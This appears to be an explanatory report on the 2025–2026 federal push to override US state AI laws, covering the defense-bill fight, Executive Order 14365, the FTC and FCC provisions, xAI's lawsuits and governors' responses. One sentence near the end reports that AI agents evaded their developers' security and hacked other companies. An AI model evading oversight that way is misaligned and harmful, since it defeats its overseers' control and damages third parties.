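# US governors and the federal push to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

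## The attempt to block state AI laws through the defense bill

Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence in the United States, but the states have done most of it. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted around 100 laws affecting AI, according to a count by the state legislatures' national association cited in PYMNTS's *Trump, GOP Lawmakers Consider Reviving Federal Ban on State AI Regulations* (2025). Congress had passed no general AI law. During 2025 and 2026, President Donald Trump and Republican leaders in Congress tried several times to stop or override the state laws, first through legislation and then through an executive order. Governors of both parties objected, including some of Trump's allies. The National Governors Association (NGA), the bipartisan body of state and territorial governors, did not take part in the joint protests of 2025.

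### Preemption and the case for it

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two forms. A federal statute or regulation can include a clause that expressly overrides certain state laws. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance when federal regulation of a field leaves no room for state rules, when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. In both forms, judges look for the purpose of Congress. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not intend to override states' ordinary powers over health and safety unless that intent is clear.

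There was very little federal law on AI from which a court could infer preemption, so a general ban on state AI laws needed a new statute, which a president cannot enact alone. An executive order gives instructions to federal officials, and agencies can preempt state law by regulation only where Congress has given them the authority. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that the order Trump signed in December 2025 "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". Michigan Public (2025) reported that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had made much the same point on X a few days before the signing, saying that only Congress could preempt state laws, and even then only "theoretically".

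The argument for having Congress block state AI laws is mostly about uniformity. A company that offers an AI product online offers it everywhere, and may have to meet as many as 50 sets of rules. A start-up with ten employees may not be able to pay lawyers to keep track of them, as Google can. The Republican majority on the Senate Commerce Committee made this case in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, complaining of "inconsistent and conflicting state-level laws" that deny small businesses and researchers any certainty. They added that a single approach would attract investment and help the country beat China in AI.

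The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, through cheaper procurement and extra tax revenue from an AI productivity boom, S&P Global (2025) reported. The tax revenue estimate depends on how much state laws would otherwise limit that boom, which is disputed.

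In Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, agreed that a patchwork of state laws is not a great outcome in the long run, though he said state lawmakers had coordinated to keep their bills fairly similar. He objected that Congress had no standard of its own to offer and said he saw instead "a push to ban states from doing anything".

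### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The first proposal was a moratorium that would bar states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a free-market think tank, had suggested the idea in 2024. He modeled it on a 1998 federal law against state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year version into that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

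That bill moved under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The Byrd Rule requires the removal of provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. According to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, a state would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access.

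How much money a state could lose was unclear. Neenan (2025), in *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act*, explains that the bill offered a new $500 million for AI, but not to states that regulated AI companies heavily. Democrats thought the text also let the Commerce Department take back some of the $42.45 billion already in the program. On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on the chamber's procedure, cleared the provision on the understanding that its conditions applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*.

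The same day, 27 June 2025, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, asking them to remove the provision. The signatories included Spencer Cox of Utah, Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma and the governors of Georgia, Tennessee and Louisiana, but not DeSantis.

The governors first cited existing state laws. Arkansas had set basic copyright rules for generative AI and prohibited sexually explicit AI images of real people. Utah required companies to disclose when someone was dealing with an AI. The governors argued that a moratorium would suspend such protections for ten years, leaving people at risk while they waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also objected to burying a sweeping change in a huge bill "without a thoughtful public debate". They agreed with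 the moratorium's supporters that AI is the next front of industrial competition with China, but denied that winning required giving up consumer protection.

The governors' letter left plenty of room for a federal law, calling their states' reforms "commonsense changes that every state, and Congress, should get behind". They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's AI policy at some length, and described the moratorium as something Congress had added. Their description of the moratorium fitted the original House text better than Cruz's Senate version, under which a state could in principle keep its laws and forgo the money.

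Four days later, on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on child safety, had agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year pause with exemptions, but then backed out. She told MeriTalk in a statement that until Congress passed protections of its own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". People on every side have cited the vote since, usually as a measure of opposition to preemption. It is a poor measure because the deal's supporters had nothing left to vote for once it collapsed, and Cruz himself voted to strike.

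### November 2025

Supporters now needed another bill, and the obvious choice was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which authorizes military spending and sets defense policy each year. Congress has enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The most recent ran to 794 pages. Because Congress treats the NDAA as a bill that must pass, sponsors of unrelated measures try to attach them to it, and late 2025 offered few alternatives. A tech lobbyist called it "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). The procedure also helps sponsors, because members can debate but not amend the final text that negotiators from the two chambers settle in conference. Anyone who dislikes a single passage has to accept it or oppose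 the whole defense bill.

On 17 November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, told Punchbowl News, a Capitol Hill newsletter, that House Republicans were "looking at" using the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to block state AI laws. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill" that evening and promised to block it. *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that it was still unclear what form the proposal would take.

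Trump joined the push on 18 November. On Truth Social he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Duball's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* notes that he had made no direct public statement during the summer fight, when only Cruz had spoken of Trump's support. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 19 November.

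DeSantis responded within hours. In a post quoted in StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, he wrote that taking away the states' jurisdiction would be "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would keep states from preventing online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, violations of intellectual property, and data centers' demands on local power and water. He called the idea "federal government overreach". Cox also posted on X against preemption. Sanders opposed the revived measure too, again arguing that states had to protect consumers while there were no federal rules.

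Sanders had softened her position by 2 December. When The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, asked about the measure, her office replied that she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration to beat China and "also protect Americans". *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) prints the statement beside her June remarks, in which she said the budget bill could not strip states of their right to regulate AI. The later statement does not mention the rights of states. The most likely explanation is that in June a Republican governor could oppose the moratorium as Congress's addition to Trump's bill, but after 18 November Trump himself was demanding it. DeSantis, already a frequent critic of the president that autumn, had less to lose by opposing it.

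On 24 November, 280 state lawmakers, some of them Republicans, asked Congress to leave preemption out of the bill. They wrote that states "must retain the flexibility to confront new digital challenges", in a letter summarised in MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). A day later, the National Association of Attorneys General sent a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general, 32 from states and the rest from territories and the District of Columbia. They pointed to state laws on deepfakes, scams and rent-setting algorithms and argued that a broad ban on state AI laws would keep states from responding quickly to new harms. Utah's attorney general signed, but Florida's and Arkansas's did not, even though their governors had spoken against preemption.

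The attempt ended on Tuesday 2 December. Thune told reporters that the White House was still looking for something that "preserves states' rights", and that "both sides are kind of dug in". Later that day, Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that leaders were looking elsewhere, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025).

### What the drafts contained

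No official text of Scalise's proposal ever appeared. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for an advocacy group opposed to the idea, noted that the public had not seen the proposal's scope or length, and that the NDAA versions already passed by the House and Senate contained no preemption. The phrase "ten-year ban" in coverage of the defense bill comes from the summer's moratorium, and there is no good evidence that any November draft ran for ten years.

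Reports suggest that the drafts were narrower, or at least that they varied. According to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*, the proposals circulating in Washington on 20 November ranged from limited preemption to language that mirrored California's new transparency law for the most advanced AI models. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) described a provision against "some state laws", mainly those of New York and California. Bloomberg later added that some versions would have replaced the state rules with a narrow set of federal standards. Politico reported talk of pairing preemption with child-safety rules.

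All of this came from unnamed sources describing texts that changed daily, so the signers of the late November letters had not seen the measure they were opposing. The state lawmakers wrote against "a blanket prohibition" and the attorneys general against a broad moratorium, which was reasonable given what Congress had tried in the summer. Neither letter shows how its signers would have responded to a narrow bill with real federal standards.

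### Why it failed

The most concrete obstacle was Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. He said that by custom, unrelated items go into the NDAA when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree", meaning the chair and the senior Democrat of the relevant committee in each chamber. This custom in effect gives senior Democrats a veto. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that Rogers opposed the measure because the four had not agreed. By early December he was saying that it had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

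The budget bill had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the NDAA can need 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren told fellow Democrats on 20 November that they had "direct control" over the outcome, which was true only if enough of them were willing to hold up a defense bill. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported that Republican leaders were not prepared to let the AI fight sink the bill, so a threat to hold it up was credible. Those leaders had also done little to win Democrats over. On 1 December, the day before Scalise gave up, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that nobody had yet brought the proposal to the leadership level.

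Republicans were divided as well. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the moratorium "a terrible provision", and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia defended the states' right to make their own AI laws. The House had passed the moratorium in the spring as part of the budget bill, but this time, as Quartz noted, it did not get that far.

The governors' influence on this outcome is harder to establish. They had no vote, and nothing on the public record shows a member of Congress changing position because of a governor. Axios did name DeSantis and Sanders among those who would be "a tough sell", and Neenan counted Republican governors among the fierce opponents. Their clearest contribution came in June, when 17 of them made it respectable for Republicans to oppose a provision in Trump's own bill. Even then Sanders, celebrating the 99–1 vote as a win for state leaders, singled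 out Blackburn for thanks. In November the governors who objected did so separately, and one of the two most prominent soon went quiet about states' rights. Rogers and the Senate Democrats could have stopped the measure without the governors.

Blackburn's later actions suggest that some of the Republican opposition was conditional. By June 2026 she was leading negotiations with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws in return for child-safety and deepfake legislation, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Rather than wait for Congress, Trump wrote on 8 December 2025, six days after Scalise's announcement, that there must be "only One Rulebook" for AI and said he would sign an executive order.

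## How the executive order puts pressure on states

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It does not void any state law. Its strongest phrase, that a national framework "must forbid State laws that conflict" with Trump's policy, describes a statute that Congress would still have to pass. The last section makes the order subject to "applicable law", so it gives officials no new powers. DeSantis and other governors called the order unlawful, but a court would probably not rule until an agency acts on it.

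The draft that leaked in November had much the same mechanisms but a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". It criticised Colorado for its law on algorithmic discrimination and California for its transparency law on the most advanced models. The final version names only Colorado. Trump's staff also added a list of subjects that the administration's proposed federal statute should leave to the states, including child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

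The order's exceptions, including the one for child safety, limit only the bill that White House advisers were to draft for Congress under section 8. Nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law, or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, overstated the child-safety exception by describing it as a carve-out from the federal preemption effort.

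### Lawsuits

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Pam Bondi did so on 9 January 2026, a day early. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order's language and names no state law as a target. Under the memo, the Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Civil Division and the office of the Solicitor General, who represents the government at the Supreme Court.

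Trump listed three grounds for these suits: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The Attorney General's judgment determines which cases the department brings but has no bearing on how judges decide them.

The interstate commerce ground rests on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long read this as also limiting what states may do, even where Congress has not legislated. Courts strike down almost any state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses. They usually uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from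 the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*.

According to the order, states sometimes "regulate beyond State borders". This is true of AI in practice, because a developer may change a model everywhere to satisfy one state. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that effects outside a state are enough to invalidate its law. The Court let stand California's ban on the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, although farmers raised nearly all of those pigs in other states. A state AI law that applies equally to local and outside developers looks much like California's pork law, so the federal government would have to show that it places an unusually heavy burden on interstate commerce.

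The argument that federal law preempts state AI laws was weak at first because there were so few federal AI rules. Sections 6 and 7 of the order are meant to add some through the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

In November 2026 the Justice Department formed another AI group. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It is unclear how the group relates to the AI Litigation Task Force.

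### The list of onerous laws

Section 4 required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy and, separately, any laws that the Task Force should take up. The order does not define "onerous". Its policy is one sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, so the department has to decide which laws are too burdensome.

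The list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", as Trump had accused Colorado of doing. It also had to include laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from some forms of compelled speech. ZwillGen expected bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules to be the likely targets. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, could not tell whether California's and New York's laws on AI companion chatbots would be included. The department could also praise state laws that promote innovation.

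It is unclear whether the list was ever published. An unofficial wiki treats it as published, but no official copy seems to be public. Under the order, a state becomes ineligible for leftover broadband money only if the list includes one of its laws, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline runs from the day the list is published.

The lawsuits do not depend on the Commerce Department's report. Section 3 lets the Attorney General challenge any conflicting state law, "including, if appropriate," those the report identifies. However, Baker Botts, a law firm, described a sequence in which the department first identifies laws for referral, and S&P Global Market Intelligence called the coming report a "road map" for the Task Force.

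### Broadband money and other grants

The funding threat in section 5 resembles Ted Cruz's version of the 2025 moratorium, which also used the BEAD broadband program, but Trump tried to impose it without a new statute. In June 2025 his administration made states rerun their bidding for broadband construction, giving more weight to low cost and more room to satellite service. States' construction plans then cost far less than the program's $42.45 billion. Estimates around the time of the order put the savings at roughly $20 billion.

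The order calls this leftover money non-deployment funds. It gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to issue a notice making states with listed AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The ban does not cover money for the construction.

It is doubtful how far federal law lets the Commerce Department tie BEAD grants to states' AI laws. The Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, and an agency can attach conditions to a grant only where a statute allows it. The 2021 law that created BEAD has no provisions on AI. The department has some discretion over how states use BEAD money for purposes other than construction, but it would have to argue that this discretion extends to a state's AI laws.

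Even Congress faces limits on the conditions it can attach to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said that such conditions must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the federal interest in the program, and not require anything unconstitutional. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the Court ruled that Congress could not coerce states into expanding Medicaid by threatening all of their existing Medicaid funding, which made up over a tenth of an average state's budget.

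The condition's link to the program's purpose is an obvious weak point. Road safety has some connection to the drinking age, but a fiber line has much less to do with a rule on hiring software. The order requires the notice to explain how fragmented AI regulation "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments", evidently to answer this objection. States could also argue that the condition was never clear to them, because they joined the program years before anyone mentioned AI. A coercion claim looks weaker, because the leftover money is a one-time sum, small beside a state's annual budget, and a state that refuses the condition keeps its construction funds.

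Section 5 also covers discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. Federal agencies were to review these programs and "determine whether" they could require states not to enact conflicting AI laws. A state that already had such a law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The order set no deadline for this review, and each agency would need authority under the statute authorizing its grants to impose such a condition.

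It is unclear whether any state had lost federal money under the order by December 2026. If the Commerce Department never published its list, the BEAD ban did not apply to any state.

### The FCC and the FTC

Under the order, two regulators might issue federal rules that override state law. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, was to open a proceeding within 90 days of the list's publication. The commission would consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. If no list was published, the 90 days never began.

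The FCC would also have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, which are not obviously a communications service. The commission lost a similar argument after it gave up its authority to impose net neutrality rules and then tried to stop states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that an agency without power to regulate a subject cannot bar states from regulating it.

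The executive order gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, until 11 March 2026 to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices, in Section 5 of the FTC Act, applies to AI. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning is that consumers expect accurate answers, so a state that makes a company distort them without telling anyone is making it deceive its customers.

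The FTC voted 2–0 for a proposed statement, which it issued on 1 July, nearly four months late. It wrote in the announcement that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological aims, and that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict. The public had until 31 July to comment. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version.

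A policy statement is a weak way to override state AI laws because it explains only how an agency reads a statute, and judges can read the statute differently. Jung (2026) had already questioned the FTC's power to override state consumer law in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*. The FTC Act has no clause that expressly preempts such laws, so preemption depends on showing that a state law conflicts with the Act.

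The proposal itself makes it harder to argue that companies cannot comply with both state and federal law. Steptoe, a law firm, pointed out that under the proposal's closing discussion, companies could satisfy both by prominently telling users that the system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they might expect. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, but that is a vaguer claim.

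### Colorado's law and xAI's lawsuit

Colorado is the only state whose AI law was criticized in the order, challenged in a lawsuit and changed. The 2024 statute, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and school admissions. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unequal effects on protected groups as well as unequal treatment. A hiring tool that rejected older applicants at a higher rate could therefore cause legal trouble for its owner even if nobody intended the disparity. Businesses also had to assess the impact of their systems, keep a risk management policy and notify the people affected.

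Trump's order claims that this "may even force AI models to produce false results". The worry has some merit for predictions of loan default, where a company that adjusts its predictions to even out results between groups may lose some accuracy. But the law required only reasonable care, not equal results, and many of the outputs it covered, such as rankings of job applicants, are not simply true or false.

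On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The suit makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company argued, among other things, that Colorado's AI Act would make developers abandon objective truth-seeking to promote the state's views on subjects like racial justice. It also claimed the law burdened interstate commerce and was unconstitutionally vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

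The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Its complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause rather than either of the two specific grounds in Trump's order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's summary, the department alleged that the law both compelled and authorized discrimination by race, sex and religion. It argued that the law compelled discrimination because a company facing liability for unequal outcomes will take race or sex into account to avoid them, and authorized it by exempting systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department may have chosen this ground because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in important equal protection cases.

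A court that fully accepted the department's argument about compulsion would also cast doubt on law outside AI, including the liability for unequal effects that federal employment law has recognized since 1971.

No court got that far. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the law because both sides had asked for it, HR Dive (2026) reported. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the stay was not a ruling on the merits, since the state was expected to replace the law soon. The judge's order gave xAI 28 days to file a new injunction motion or an amended complaint once Colorado finished its regulations or passed a replacement law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

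The replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Arnold & Porter's comparison shows how much went:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Businesses using AI | Impact assessments, a risk management policy and notices | Notice beforehand; after an adverse decision, a right to correct data and to human review |
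| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a major decision | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences one |
| Enforcement | State attorney general only | State attorney general only |

Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law for years before this retreat. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed "reservations" when he signed it in 2024, and xAI's complaint quoted him approvingly, along with five other prominent Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, the man it was suing, KUNC (2026) reported. Polis had even supported the ten-year moratorium in Congress, according to EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium. The legislature had postponed the law in August 2025, and Polis released the outline of a replacement in March 2026, before xAI sued. The order and the lawsuit did not start the process, but they probably helped people who already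 wanted a weaker law.

The retreat did not satisfy the FTC. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency wrote in its July proposal that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" because its liability rules might still push developers to alter their models' outputs.

It is unclear whether xAI's case has ended, or how. EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the claims moot, leaving nothing in them for the court to decide. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described the litigation as continuing and enforcement as still suspended, but this is a single report on a small AI news site. There is no sign of a ruling on the merits.

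### Minnesota and California

The Justice Department sided with xAI again in August 2026, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns pictures of real people into fake nudes. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, signed it in May after near-unanimous votes in both chambers. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), the company accepted that the state had an interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent, but argued that the ban violated the First Amendment.

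The department filed a statement of interest in this case, a brief that lets the federal government give its view of a lawsuit without joining as a party. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department invoked Trump's order and argued that the Minnesota law covered more of the body than federal law does, so it would apply to a fake image "of a shirtless man in a swimming pool". The department also warned states against measures that hinder "national and economic security".

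The filing is awkward for an administration that had promised to leave child safety to the states, even though the example of the shirtless man raises a fair point about drafting. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, cited Grok's record in his own filing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days.

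Despite the federal brief, Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to block the law while the case continued. The court had already refused xAI emergency relief on 31 July. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reasons were that xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the public interest favored the state but did not decide the First Amendment question, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted. xAI appealed the same day, and the law stayed in force.

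In California, xAI sued in December 2025 over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block reported that the trial court there also refused a preliminary injunction, and that xAI appealed. xAI, not the AI Litigation Task Force, started all three cases.

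## How individual governors answered the order

Trump's order gives instructions only to federal officials, so it required nothing of governors. Those who disliked it could criticize it and keep making AI law, but they needed their legislatures to pass new statutes. In Florida and Utah, Republican legislative leaders were more willing than the governors to follow the White House.

### DeSantis and Florida's AI Bill of Rights

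On 8 December 2025, DeSantis wrote that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, and he also objected to how Congress was trying to do it. *Trump goes to war with states over AI* (Northey and Clark, 2025) quotes his complaint that Congress had not proposed "any coherent regulatory scheme" and only wanted to stop states from acting for ten years, which would be "an AI amnesty". This objection leaves room for a federal law with real rules. He repeated the objection in June 2026, after reports that the White House was trying again, writing that preemption "without enacting a sensible federal framework" would be an amnesty for Big Tech, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

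Florida Governor Ron DeSantis announced his own AI rules on 4 December, a week before the order was signed. The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) describes an "AI Bill of Rights" that would let parents read their children's conversations with a chatbot, limit when they used it and get alerts about worrying behavior. Companies would have to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI. They could not use a person's name or image without consent, or offer AI as licensed therapy. Insurers could not deny a claim based on AI alone, and state agencies could not use DeepSeek or other Chinese-made tools. A companion proposal on data centers would keep their costs off residents' utility bills and let local governments reject them.

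The order lists child safety and data centers among the subjects that Congress should leave to the states. The White House opposed the bill anyway. The Daily Signal reported that in February 2026 White House officials contacted Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, and his staff about opposing it. Perez's spokeswoman told the outlet that states "should not interfere" with Trump's ability to lead on AI.

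The bill that reached the Florida Senate, SB 482, would have required a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, a program that imitates an emotional relationship. A company could have faced fines of $50,000 if it did not fix a violation within 45 days, and might have owed up to $10,000 to a child it had recklessly allowed to use the chatbot (Caputo, *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 35–2 on 4 March, but it died in the House on 13 March without a vote (Florida Senate bill history, 2026).

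DeSantis then added the AI Bill of Rights to a special session he had called to redraw the state's congressional districts. On 28 April the Senate passed it again, 37–1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Minutes after the House opened that morning, House Speaker Perez had told members that they would not take it up. He pointed to Trump's order and said that AI was "bigger than just one state" (Florida Phoenix, *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills*, 2026).

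It is unclear how much the order and the calls from Washington mattered here. Perez and DeSantis had been feuding since Perez took over the House, and that same morning Perez also turned away the governor's unrelated vaccine bill. The White House gave Perez a good reason to turn away the AI bill, but he might well have done so anyway. The bill also had critics on its merits. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) called it "troublingly broad and vague", while the one senator who voted against it in April, Republican Erin Grall, thought it too weak, partly because it gave families no right to sue.

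The data center proposal did become law. SB 484, which DeSantis signed on 7 May, makes large data centers pay for their own utilities but is narrower than he had asked for, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). The Kiowa County Press' *Florida has new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) cites a Florida Politics report that the House had rewritten the bill after conversations with the White House. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also used existing law to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company knowingly put profits ahead of consumer safety.

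Days after the signing, DeSantis vowed that the order would not stop Florida from making its own AI policy. He was legally correct, but he needed the Florida House to pass his AI Bill of Rights, and it will not have become law when term limits force him out of office in January 2027.

### Newsom and California's frontier AI law

Governor Newsom of California replied on the day of the signing. In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, he accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, and said that Trump and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, were "running a con". He also made an argument close to DeSantis's, that Republicans in Washington had failed to pass even basic consumer protections for AI, so giving them sole control would in practice mean having no safeguards.

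Newsom also argued that regulation does not drive companies away, citing the fact that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were based in California. This is weaker evidence than he suggested, because most of California's advantage in technology is older than its AI laws, and the most important of those laws had not yet taken effect.

That law was SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, to set out how they will prevent a catastrophe such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. They must also file risk assessments and report critical safety incidents. In March 2026, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described SB 53 and New York's similar law as likely to be among the first federal targets. Many other California laws were also at risk, including those on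 deepfakes, watermarks, robocalls and performers' likenesses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, promised to go to court if the administration tried to enforce the order, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. The Justice Department does not seem to have challenged SB 53 since.

California kept regulating AI in 2026. In March, Newsom ordered officials to explore stricter privacy and security standards for companies selling AI to the state (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). In May, he told agencies to study AI's effects on the labor market, including layoffs (StateScoop, 2026). In early September, he signed a law under which the state will certify independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks.

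Newsom went further on 18 September, after reports that AI agents had evaded their developers' security and hacked other companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks for recommendations on four changes to state law:

- placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having such auditors verify the safety documents that companies already file
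- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and checking regularly that it works
- adding losses of control over an AI to the incidents that companies must report

The kill switch comes from a tougher safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order is weaker than that headline suggests, because it imposes none of these ideas and instead asks a state agency to advise Newsom by 16 November on whether they would work. His deadlines for setting up the certification system fall in May and December 2027, after he leaves office.

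The laws he signed on 30 September have more immediate force. Employers may not rely on AI alone to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Companies that make synthetic genes must verify their customers and check what they ship. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also announces an order declaring that California will keep using the term "Artificial Intelligence", apparently a joke about the White House, which had started using "super intelligence".

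Newsom's actions matched his words more closely than DeSantis's did, mainly because California's legislature was at least as keen on regulation as he was. Trump's order does not seem to have slowed him, and he used the lack of federal action to justify doing more.

### Cox and the Utah bill

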